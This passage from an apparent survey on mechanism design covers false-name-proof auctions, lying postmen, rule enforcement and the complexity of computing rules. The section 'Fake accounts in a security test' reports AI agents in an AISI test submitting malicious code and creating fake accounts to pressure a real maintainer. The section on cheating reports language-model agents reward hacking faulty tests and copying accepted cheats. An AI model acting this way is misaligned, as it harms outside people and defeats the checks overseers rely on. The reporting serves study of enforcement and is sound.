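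The lie in the last step needs only one name. If prices are low enough that bidders gain nothing from using false names, a bidder can gain by exaggerating under a single name. The theorem applies to every possible auction, so a computer searching for better rules cannot find an exception.

Designers who want a false-name-proof auction must accept that items will sometimes go to bidders who value them less than others do. The simplest such auction sells all the items as one lot under the second-price rule. A bidder gains nothing from extra names because only one name can win, and the other bids can only raise its price. But if ten bidders each want a different item and value it at 10, this auction achieves a total value of 10 out of a possible 100.

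Yokoo's Minimal Bundle auction wastes less. It starts with the highest bid, gives that bidder only the items it needs, and works down the list, skipping any bid that overlaps with an earlier winner's. Each winner pays the highest rival bid that overlaps with its own bundle. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, a bidder who offers 100 for A and B pays 70, because another bidder offered 70 for B and D. If the first bidder bought the two items under separate names, it would pay 50 for A and 70 for B.

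Even with this improvement, the Minimal Bundle auction can lose value. If two real bidders each offer 80 for one slot and a third offers 100 for both, the auction gives both slots to the third bidder and loses 60 of the possible 160. Conitzer and Yokoo report a 2010 result that, under certain conditions, no false-name-proof auction has a much better worst case than selling everything as one lot.

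The problem is even worse in voting. In a vote between two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, but a voter who votes from enough email addresses can always win. Conitzer showed that the best false-name-proof rule is the *unanimity rule*, under which an option wins if it gets every vote cast, and otherwise a fair coin decides. Extra votes don't help, because a single dissenting vote already forces the coin toss. But an option with 100 supporters and one opponent wins only half the time. With more than two options, the best rule is to draw two of them at random and apply the unanimity rule to those.

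### Names that cost something

These results assume that names are free and nobody checks them. A designer who knows a little more about the names can do much better.

Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a voter and that each false name costs at least 0.05 in effort or money. The designer can then give an option a 50% chance of winning in a tie and add 5 percentage points for each vote by which it leads, so that a lead of 10 votes is decisive. A vote cast under a false name raises the chance of winning by at most 5 points, so it is never worth more than it costs. If a false name costs just over 0.01, the designer can add only one point per vote, and an option needs a lead of 50 to be certain of winning. Few elections with a large electorate are that close, so the result is nearly always the same as under majority rule.

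Checking identities can take even less work, because the organiser need not check everyone. If A leads and B has $n_B$ votes, the organiser asks $n_B + 1$ of A's supporters to identify themselves. A person with several names can answer for only one of them. The organiser removes any names that nobody answers for and starts again with the rest. In the 100-to-1 vote, checking two people can give the majority a certain win instead of a coin toss, but a vote of 51 to 50 would need 51 checks.

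The auction of the two slots also needs two checks. If the auctioneer asks both winning names for identification, the bidder behind them can provide it for only one, and that name then loses to the bid of 100. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that, in general, the organiser must identify every group of names that one agent could profitably have used and check at least two names in each.

An organiser who can see which accounts have befriended which others can also exclude any account whose only connection to a set of trusted accounts runs through a single other account. A user can easily link invented accounts to one another, but strangers will probably refuse to link to them. If up to $k$ users might conspire, the organiser excludes accounts whose connections to the trusted set all run through $k$ or fewer others, and repeats this until no more accounts are excluded. Some honest users with few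 friends also lose their vote this way.

### Hidden and invented letters

False names change how many agents appear to take part. Agents can also deceive one another about the work they have to do, as in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's example of two postmen. Each postman receives a sack of letters and must return to the post office after delivering them. Before setting out, they may exchange letters under a rule that maximizes the product of the distances they save. They can misreport their letters only if the sacks are closed, because each must then declare what it has.

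The addresses in the example lie on a loop 8 units long. Agent 1 has a letter for address b, which is 1 unit from the post office, and one for f, which is 3 units away in the other direction. Agent 2 has a letter for e, on the far side of the loop. Each would walk 8 units alone. Whoever delivers to e can pass all the other addresses without walking any further, so two honest agents toss a coin to decide who delivers everything. Each then walks 4 units on average.

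Now agent 1 hides the letter for b. Agent 1 then appears to have only 6 units of work, so it cannot reasonably accept a deal that makes it walk 8. The only sensible division gives both declared letters to agent 2, who walks 8 units. Agent 1 secretly delivers the hidden letter, walking 2 units to b and back. Together they walk 10 units instead of 8.

The agents reached this deal because they could only divide the letters in a few fixed ways. Rosenschein and Zlotkin therefore let them agree on a weighted lottery in which one agent delivers everything. If the declared loads would cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ separately and $C$ together, the product of savings is largest when agent 1 has to do all the work with probability

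$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2C}$$

If both agents declare honestly, agent 1 has a 1/2 probability of having to walk the round. Hiding the letter lowers this to 3/8, which saves agent 1 an average of 1 unit. But with probability 5/8, agent 1 doesn't walk the round and must make a separate trip to b, which adds 1.25 units on average. Hiding the letter therefore no longer helps agent 1, because it now expects to walk 4.25 units instead of 4.

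Inventing a letter can also help an agent under fixed divisions. In another example, both postmen have letters for the same two addresses, one near and one far. Agent 1 claims an additional letter for a place well beyond the near address, so that it gets the near side. Under the lottery, this lie hurts agent 1, because its inflated workload gives it a 3/4 chance of having to deliver everything. An invented letter can still help on other maps, but if agent 2 has to deliver the letters, agent 1 is caught because it cannot hand over the invented one. A large enough fine for being caught then makes honesty agent 1's best strategy. The fine does not deter the lie if agent 1 can quickly write a piece of junk mail to hand over, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin call a *decoy*.

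How well the lottery works depends on how costs combine. Costs are *subadditive* if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. They are *concave* if, in addition, any new tasks $Z$ add at least as much to a small set $X$ as to a larger set $Y$ that contains it:

$$c(X \cup Z) - c(X) \;\geq\; c(Y \cup Z) - c(Y)$$

| Lie | Fixed divisions | Lottery for all the work, subadditive costs | Lottery for all the work, concave costs |
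|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a task | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Inventing a task the agent cannot produce | can pay | can pay without a fine | never pays |
| Inventing a task the agent can produce | can pay | can pay | never pays |

Concavity has the same form as the condition that protects VCG from false names, with tasks in place of bidders. Sending faxes satisfies concavity if the only cost is one charge per destination. Postal rounds satisfy it only if the streets never form a loop. One of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's maps violates it because a decoy address on agent 1's route adds nothing to that route but adds 2 units to the joint round.

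This repair sacrifices much less than the one for auctions. When costs are subadditive, one agent carrying all the letters never walks further than two agents sharing them would walk in total, so the lottery adds no distance, though one agent does all the work. The designer must remove some legal moves, however, because if the lottery may also divide the letters between the agents, an agent can again gain by hiding a letter, even when costs are concave.

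### Fake accounts in a security test

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recently failed to anticipate some of the actions open to the AI agents they were testing. They had asked the agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had given them internet access to download tools. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI had switched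 off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But a better briefing might not have prevented the attacks. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real person outside the test did not lower the attack rate.

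### Longer lists or broader rules

Someone who favours detailed models could answer the false-name example by adding false names to the model, as Yokoo and colleagues did. Once an agent's private information includes its names, the revelation principle holds again and a computer can search for the best mechanism. The addition was also short, because it covers any number of names and any bids made under them without listing individual manipulations.

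A broad rule protects the designer against unforeseen moves within a class that somebody has already noticed, but not against moves outside that class. For example, the standard definition of a false-name-proof auction does not cover a bidder who abandons a winning name, and researchers later needed a stronger definition for that case. The standard definition also does not cover collusion between real bidders. Yokoo notes that an auction can be safe from groups of colluding bidders but vulnerable to false names, or the reverse.

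Whether such protection is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how common the move is. In the two-slot example, with a bid of 80 on each slot and a rival bid of 100 for the pair, the two single-slot bids may come from two real bidders or from one bidder using two names.

| Rule | Value realised if the bidders are real | Value realised if one bidder holds both names |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 160 | 80 |
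| Selling the pair as one lot | 100 | 100 |
| VCG with checks on both winners | 160 | 100 |

If the second case has probability $q$, VCG realises $160 - 80q$ on average, which is more than 100 as long as $q$ is below 3/4. A designer who cannot check names should therefore tolerate a good deal of cheating before giving up VCG, if the aim is total value and these figures are typical. But $q$ depends on the rule. Past sales in which false names brought no advantage are weak evidence of how many will appear once they do, especially among software agents that can open accounts easily. Checks avoid this problem if they cost less than the value they protect and if an agent cannot borrow someone else's identity.

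It also matters whether the move passes through the mechanism. However a bidder obtains its extra names, they can affect the sale only as bids, so a payment rule can make all of them unprofitable. Carroll's client has similar protection, because an unknown action can affect the client only through the output. Mythos 5, by contrast, acted on people outside the test, and no scoring rule inside the test would have compensated them. A scoring rule could have removed the reward for data obtained that way, but only if AISI could tell how the agent had obtained it.

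A longer list of prohibitions would also have been a poor remedy, since an agent that searches widely for a solution may find a route that the list omits. AISI is instead adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and finer controls on network access. With these controls, the designer can allow only the few connections the task requires, instead of trying to list every way to misuse the internet.

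## Enforcing rules on agents that can break them

In the telephone market, MCI earns 2 cents a minute by bidding honestly. It could instead keep the whole 20-cent payment by winning the call and never connecting it. Honest bidding is proven to be best only among possible bids, so the proof doesn't rule out this plan.

Hurwicz made the same objection to equilibria in general. Some economists call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing, since no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz replied that this argument considers only legal strategies and assumes someone will produce the outcomes the rules specify. A strategy that is best in this legal game may be a poor choice in what he called the *true game*, where players can also break the rules.

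### When rules count as enforced

Under Hurwicz's strong definition, enforcement succeeds if, for every illegal strategy, a player has a legal one that leaves them better off whatever the others do. A weak version requires only that the legal strategy leave the player no worse off. He doubted that designers could achieve even this, because a normally law-abiding player may have no reason to obey once everyone else is breaking the rules.

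Roger Myerson therefore proposed a condition that considers only what happens while the others obey. Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, restate it. Let $C_i$ be player $i$'s legal strategies and $D_i$ all its feasible ones. For every legal combination $c_{-i}$ of the others' strategies and every illegal $d_i$, there must be a legal $c_i$ with

$$U_i(c_i, c_{-i}) > U_i(d_i, c_{-i})$$

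Trockel and Haake object that players may move together to an illegal equilibrium that they all prefer. Suppose two drone operators must obey a speed limit, and each can report the other. The table gives one operator's payoff.

| | Other operator obeys | Other operator speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeys** | 3 | 1 |
| **Speeds** | 2 | 5 |

An operator that speeds alone gets reported and earns 2 instead of 3, so Myerson's condition holds. But if both speed, neither reports the other and each earns 5. To satisfy the strong definition, the designer would have to penalize each operator by more than 4 when both speed, and someone other than the two operators would have to detect the speeding.

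### Guarding the guardians

Whoever enforces the rules may also be corrupt. Hurwicz took his lecture's title from the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?" If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and enforcement looks impossible.

Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic and described several ways to end the chain. Some devices need no guard, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he called *intervenors*, have the integrity to refuse bribes and the power to discipline others. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle, where the first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

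Self-interest alone can also motivate enforcement. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers.

Hurwicz did not claim that such remedies always work, and cited Prohibition as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively. Trockel and Haake's objection applies to the circle of guards, since the three guards could agree to split the treasure. Hurwicz considered physical devices perhaps the least important of his answers. They matter much more for software agents, because a designer can often build the equivalent of the spikes into the network.

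### Making violations impossible

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a choice between *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, and enforcement by punishment.

Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, propose a form of regimentation for groups of agents with different makers. In their example, many clients share a database, and each query costs one unit of budget so that no client can crowd out the rest. A regulator hands out the budgets, and clients may pass units to one another. Since nobody can trust a stranger's program to keep an honest count, every client gets a *controller*, a trusted program that keeps the client's budget where the client cannot alter it. A query then goes through four steps:

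1. The client sends the query to its controller.
2. If the budget is zero, the controller drops the query.
3. Otherwise, the controller subtracts one unit and forwards the query to the database's controller, along with a digital fingerprint of the rules it applies.
4. The second controller checks that the fingerprint matches its own rules and delivers the query.

The controllers can also act unprompted. In a refinement of the example, a client that makes no query for 10 seconds loses its remaining budget to the regulator.

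Minsky and Ungureanu assume nothing about how the agents work and treat them only as senders and receivers of messages. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden messages, because a message has no effect unless a rule gives it one.

The designer must still define the legal messages carefully. One rule lets a client transfer $v$ units to another client if $v$ is at least zero and no more than the sender's budget. Without the first condition, a client could transfer −5 units, which would add 5 to its budget and take 5 from the other client's. The controllers would carry out this theft because every message in it would be legal.

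Controllers also govern only the messages that pass through them. Clients use them because the database accepts no other queries, but a client with no budget left could still get a friend to e-mail it the answers. The controllers must also be trustworthy. If the designer fears only accidents, each controller can run on its client's own machine. By Minsky and Ungureanu's typical figures, a message that takes 100 milliseconds across the internet without controllers would then take about 102. But a client that meant to cheat could tamper with a controller on its own machine, so the designer would need certified controllers elsewhere, and the message would take about 300 milliseconds.

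A single central coordinator would take about 200, but by the same estimates it becomes congested at about 500 messages a second for the whole group. With separate controllers, capacity grows with the number of members. The guardian problem remains, but the designer has to vouch for copies of one standard program instead of every agent that joins.

*Electronic institutions* extend this approach to whole organisations. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues model a Spanish fish market as a network of *scenes*, such as registration, the auction and payment. Each scene's protocol fixes what a participant in a given role may say at each point. Another trusted program, the *governor*, handles all of an agent's messages, and only admissible ones take effect. When a buyer wins a box of fish, the system deducts the price from the buyer's credit. The agents still decide which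 roles to seek, when to join or leave and what to say.

In such an institution, messages represent physical actions, and a message may be false. The governor can stop a buyer from bidding out of turn, but it cannot check whether the seller described the fish in the box correctly.

Some researchers also think that agents should be able to break rules. d'Inverno and colleagues report the argument that an agent may sometimes serve the system's goals better by doing so. For example, a drone with a failing battery should cross a closed corridor rather than crash. If the system blocked every violation, the designer would also have to list an exception for each such case.

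### Watching and punishing

The alternative is to leave violations possible and make them unprofitable. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani do this with two kinds of rule. The first defines what counts as a violation, such as parking without paying. The second attaches a sanction, in this case a fine of 50 euros. In the system described in their short paper *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (2011), the agents' observable actions are continuously monitored, their results are determined, and sanctions are imposed where the rules call for them.

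A violation is defined as a state of the world, so the monitor doesn't need a list of the ways to reach it. A car parked without payment is a violation whether the driver forgot to pay or never meant to.

Predicting whether the fine will work takes much more knowledge. Bulling and Dastani's model requires the possible states, the conditions and effects of every combination of actions, and the agents' preferences over what may happen. The norms succeed if every equilibrium of the resulting game produces the behaviour the designer wants. Bulling and Dastani add in *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016) that the same method can show whether any set of norms and sanctions would succeed.

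A simple case shows why the preferences matter. Suppose a violation gains an agent 10 and the monitor detects it 20% of the time. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, it expects to make $10 - 0.2F$, where $F$ is the fine. The fine deters the agent only if it is above 50. For a gain $g$ and a probability of detection $p$, the condition is

$$F > \frac{g}{p}$$

| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed, for a gain of 10 | Fine must exceed, for a gain of 15 |
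|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 |
| 20% | 50 | 75 |
| 5% | 200 | 300 |
| 0% | no fine is enough | no fine is enough |

A designer who estimates the gain from a violation at 10 and sets the fine at 60 will fail to deter an agent that gains 15 from it. Agents can also choose among violations, so a single fine for all of them must exceed the largest value of $g/p$. If the monitor can never detect one of the profitable violations, no fine is large enough.

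The designer must also be able to collect fines. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can leave an open system and rejoin under a new identity. Requiring a deposit would solve this, but fines could then be no larger than the deposit, and honest agents without the money could not join.

Alechina and colleagues therefore do without fines. In their example, agents post content on the web and check one another's posts for problems such as copyrighted images. An agent spends a token to post and earns tokens for finding a bad post, which the system then discards. Suppose first that 5% of posts break the rules by accident. A checker who finds one earns 20 tokens, so each check earns one token on average. With enough agents who are patient enough, the system has an approximate equilibrium in which somebody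 checks every post. It also has an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything.

If agents break the rules on purpose, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. Suppose checkers caught every bad post. Agents would stop submitting them, so checkers would find nothing and would start to skip the work and claim to have looked. Bad posts would then get through, and agents would start submitting them again.

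But the designer can make violations as rare as desired. Suppose a bad post is worth four times as much to its author as a good one, and the system requests checks on three quarters of posts, chosen at random after submission. A bad post is then worth 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average, the same as a good one, so authors have no reason to prefer bad posts. A designer who tolerates 1% bad posts can keep checking worthwhile by paying 100 tokens for each one found. This again depends on knowing the agents' gains. If a bad post were worth five times as much as a good one, it would bring its author 1.25 on average, and authors would gain most by submitting only bad posts.

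### Laws that agents have reason to keep

A designer could do without guards by choosing a law that agents gain nothing by breaking. Tennenholtz (1998) looks for such laws in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. The traffic laws for robots lacked this property, since a robot could save time by skipping its prescribed wait.

Tennenholtz considers two agents that each want the best guaranteed result, like a contractor paid for what it can promise to deliver. The law restricts their strategies to the sets $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ and must guarantee each agent some minimum payoff chosen by the designer. For the law to be *stable*, an agent must not be able to guarantee itself more by breaking it while the other obeys. For the first agent, this means that every forbidden strategy $s'$ satisfies

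$$\min_{t \in \bar T} U_1(s', t) \;\leq\; \max_{s \in \bar S}\, \min_{t \in \bar T} U_1(s, t)$$

The same must hold for the second agent, and all of an agent's permitted strategies must guarantee it the same payoff.

In one of Tennenholtz's examples, two investors each choose among options A, B, C and D.

| Second investor's choice | If the first chooses A | If the first chooses B |
|---|---|---|
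| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If the designer tells the first investor to choose A, the second can switch to D and earn 2. If the designer tells the first to choose B, the second can switch to C. But if the law requires only that both choose A or B, the second investor doesn't know which the first will choose. Either C or D could then leave it with nothing, so it does better to obey. The less specific instruction is more stable because each investor's freedom deters the other from cheating.

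This works only for agents that plan for the worst case. If the second investor learns that the first chooses A 60% of the time, D is worth 1.2 on average, and an investor who cares about averages will break the law. Software agents with published code could be this easy to predict. The designer must also know every option, because a fifth investment that paid 2 in both columns would make the law unstable.

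Some games have no stable law. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose A or B. One gains if their choices match, and the other gains if they differ. An inspector and a smuggler choosing between two harbours are in much the same position.

### Cheating that spreads after detection

Fines and stable laws both rely on agents weighing what they would gain from a violation against what they would lose. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that language-model agents also respond to what other agents have done, even when a check has caught those actions. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

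Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. But an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In Hurwicz's terms, the instructions defined the legal game, and the check rewarded an illegal move in the true game.

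In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The next table shows how often agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in several of these experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest code | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
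| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Among agents shown an audit note that the cheater had paid a penalty, two thirds still copied the cheat. The note didn't include the size of the penalty or the likelihood of another audit, so the result doesn't show how agents would respond to a known fine.

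Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it may look like permission and because it gives them working code that passes the test. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method. A designer who publicises violations to deter them may therefore teach other agents how to commit them.

Agents cheated even without an example to follow. When Vaid told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. That statement seems to explain most of the cheating. Of the 68 agents that read it while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it.

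Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours without any labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Where planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

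The models differed greatly in how often they cheated. One accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. The designer of an open system cannot choose which models join. All the tasks were programming problems that honest agents could not pass, so cheating rates may be lower where agents can succeed by following the rules.

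Vaid recommends that a system accept only code that passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. Hidden tests would make the check reward agents for following the instructions. A controller could also keep rejected code out of the shared record, although Vaid has not tested whether this stops the copying.

### How much listing enforcement brings back

How much agent behaviour the designer must model depends mainly on where a violation takes effect. If it can take effect only through the mechanism, the designer only has to make the mechanism reject every move that the rules don't already list as legal. For example, a drone reservation system can reject a second booking for the same corridor regardless of why an agent attempts it.

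The system cannot stop a drone from flying without a reservation, so the designer needs a way to recognise the violation and a penalty large enough to deter it. The description "in the corridor without a reservation" covers every such flight. The designer can also set the penalty without listing the flights, given an upper limit on what a flight is worth to an operator and a lower limit on the chance of detecting it. If no unauthorised flight is worth more than €1,000 and radar catches at least half of them, any fine above €2,000 that the regulator can collect makes all of them unprofitable, including those nobody foresaw.

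This is a worst-case guarantee like those for contracts, and it requires two numbers instead of a complete model of the operators. A stable social law requires far more information, because a single strategy missing from the model can make the law unstable. But the two numbers still depend on assumptions about what agents can do. If an operator finds a way to hide its drones from the radar, the chance of detection falls to zero and the fine no longer deters it. The designer doesn't have to list most of the operators' actions, but does have to think hard about the ones that would stop the monitor from detecting violations.

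## The cost of computing good rules

Setting rules can take a lot of work even though, unlike modelling agents, it doesn't require predicting anyone's strategy. The second-price rule can be stated in one sentence for any number of bidders, but a designer who specifies a mechanism case by case must choose an outcome for every combination of reports. Five agents with ten possible types each can make 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 combinations. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, no agent may gain from any of its nine possible lies in any of these cases, which means the mechanism must satisfy 5 × 100,000 × 9 = 4.5 million inequalities.

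This comparison is unfair because it sets a rule that Vickrey had already found against one that the computer still has to find. Finding a rule, checking that it works and playing under it are separate tasks. A rule can be very hard to find but easy to check, and the agents, not the designer, do the computation needed to play.

### Finding a mechanism

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is *NP-complete* if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem whose solutions are this easy to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

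Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that finding the best deterministic mechanism, one without lotteries, is NP-complete when agents cannot make payments. This holds even with only two agents and a designer who wants to maximize total utility, whether honesty must be a dominant strategy or only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

The proof for dominant strategies starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether a network contains $K$ points of which no two are linked. Conitzer and Sandholm translate any such network into a design problem:

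1. Each agent has one type for every point in the network.
2. If both agents report the same point, the mechanism can choose a good outcome worth 2 to each or a poor one worth 1 to each.
3. If they report two linked points, one agent gets a very large payoff and the other gets 1.
4. The agent that gets 1 could instead name the other agent's point, and it would gain by doing so if that point had the good outcome.

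The mechanism therefore cannot give the good outcome to two linked points without tempting somebody to lie. It reaches the designer's target only if it can give the good outcome to $K$ points with no links between them, so a fast method for designing mechanisms would also solve the network problem quickly.

A later paper by Conitzer and Sandholm, *Automated Mechanism Design* (2003), showed that the problem stays NP-complete when only one agent has private information. Payments help when the designer wants to maximize total utility and does not count payments as a loss, because VCG is then an optimal mechanism. For other objectives, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with payments. According to *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026), the case where the agents' payments must add up to zero, so that whatever one pays goes to the others, is unsolved.

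### Why lotteries make the search easier

With two agents, ten types each and four outcomes, there are 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, deterministic mechanisms. Allowing lotteries over outcomes makes the number infinite, but the best mechanism becomes much easier to find. If two mechanisms each give agents no reason to lie, then tossing a coin to choose between them gives agents no reason to lie either. The computer can therefore move gradually from one acceptable mechanism towards a better one, without getting stuck at one that beats everything near it but is not the best overall. Deterministic mechanisms can't be mixed this way without becoming lotteries, so improving one may require changing the outcomes for many combinations of types at once.

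*Complexity of Mechanism Design* gives a small example of what lotteries add. The first agent has two equally likely types, and the second has one. The designer must choose outcome A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, type 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent, type 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The designer would prefer to choose C for type 1 and A for type 2, for an average total of 6. But an agent of type 1 would then claim to be type 2, because A is worth 1 to it and C is worth nothing. The best deterministic mechanism chooses B for type 1, which lowers the average to 5. B is worth 2 to that agent, although 1 would be enough for it to report its type truthfully. A coin toss between B and C gives it an expected value of exactly 1 and raises the average to 5.5.

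Conitzer and Sandholm point out that their complexity results alone nearly prove that lotteries sometimes help. If lotteries never helped, a designer could find the value of the best deterministic mechanism by solving the easier problem that allows lotteries, and every problem in NP could then be solved quickly.

If the rules can choose outcomes by lottery, the design problem is the linear programme described earlier, which a computer can solve in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. This holds with or without payments and for any objective that is easy to compute. However, Conitzer notes that many real applications would not accept a random outcome.

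Lotteries also don't shrink the table. With $n$ agents and $T$ types each, it has $T^n$ rows, so ten agents with ten types each need 10 billion rows. A computer with a thousand times the capacity could handle three more agents. Using Bayes–Nash equilibrium cuts the truth-telling constraints in the five-agent example from 4.5 million to 450, because each constraint averages over the other agents' types, but the mechanism still needs an outcome for all 100,000 type combinations.

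The dissertation chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* reports how many seconds a commercial solver took, on hardware from the early 2000s, to solve random problems with four outcomes and four types per agent.

| Agents | No lotteries, honesty dominant | Lotteries, honesty dominant | No lotteries, Bayes–Nash | Lotteries, Bayes–Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
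| 5 | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |

In the easiest setting, with lotteries and Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the solver handled seven agents in 33 seconds, but with eight the programme exceeded the 400-megabyte limit. Adding outcomes mattered much less, and a problem with 100 outcomes took under 2 seconds. Modern computers would do far better on all of these, but the growth from row to row would remain.

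The number of types can also grow exponentially with the number of items. A bidder who values each of ten items either a lot or a little has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible types, and three such bidders can make about a billion combinations of reports. Describing the bidders item by item keeps the description short, but under standard assumptions, no fast method can then find the highest-revenue auction in general, even if the auction can use lotteries, so the designer has to settle for an approximation.

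The chapter defends the approach on the grounds that small problems can be worth as much as large ones. For example, auctioning two Picassos might raise as much money as auctioning a million plane tickets.

### Finding a social law

Searching for social laws by computer is no easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, one that always leaves each agent a lawful way to get where it needs to go, is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. They then looked for conditions that would make the problem tractable. Their first was that only a few combinations of actions and laws matter in any one state, which by itself does not help. The problem becomes polynomial if three more conditions hold as well:

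- The number of states that agents must be able to travel between stays below a fixed limit.
- For each pair of these states, some lawful plan passes through the same sequence of states whatever the other agents do.
- Each such plan is very short, with a length of order $\log n / \log\log n$ for $n$ states.

If a designer drops any of the three, the problem is NP-complete again.

The robots on a grid violate the first and third conditions. Any point can be a destination, so the number of destinations and the length of a trip both grow with the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz nevertheless found good traffic laws for the grid by hand. An NP-completeness result applies to a method that must work for every possible system, but a designer usually has one system with a regular layout.

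Regularity can also make good rules easier to compute. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for *modular* agents, whose state consists of a small number of components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. Each component must have only a few possible states, and only a few laws may affect how it changes. For instance, a robot's movements might depend on some traffic laws but not on a law about shutting windows after opening them.

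Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also considered laws simple enough for agents with poor sensors. The simplest kind permits the same actions in every state, so an agent can obey it without observing anything. Deciding whether a useful law of this kind exists is still NP-hard. The search takes polynomial time if agents can block one another but not otherwise alter the effects of one another's actions, and if few actions are available in every state. A computer can then try every possible law.

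### Checking a given rule

Once someone has proposed a mechanism as a table, a computer can check it in polynomial time by testing each inequality. Even 4.5 million inequalities take little computation. A general proof, like the one for the second-price rule, makes this check unnecessary.

Shoham and Tennenholtz argue that a designer can prove a law useful without simulating every agent's planning. For example, one can show the value of keeping to the right without simulating any driver's route. They therefore reject as clearly false the objection that designing a law is harder than planning routes because it requires such simulation.

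They are right about checking, but the example shows little about finding rules, because everyone already knows this rule. The rule also prevents only head-on collisions. Traffic Law 2 needed eight clauses to prevent every kind of collision and still let every robot arrive, and Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that it might seem strange at first. The designer doesn't have to simulate the agents but needs considerable ingenuity to write the rules.

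Some laws are also hard to check. Suppose a designer has a useful law and wants to make it minimal by lifting unnecessary prohibitions one at a time. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show that even deciding whether the law would remain useful after lifting one prohibition is NP-hard. In their proof, the newly permitted action leaves one agent unsure how the other will behave from then on. The law remains useful only if the first agent has a plan that lets it learn as it goes and succeed against every possible behaviour, and determining whether such a plan exists is hard.

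The difficulty disappears if each agent's goal is to follow one fixed plan. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's algorithm goes through one agent's plan step by step, tracking every state the other agent could have reached by then. It forbids only the actions that would prevent the first agent from following its plan, then repeats the process with the roles reversed. This produces a minimal law in polynomial time. But the designer must know both plans, which the designer of an open system does not.

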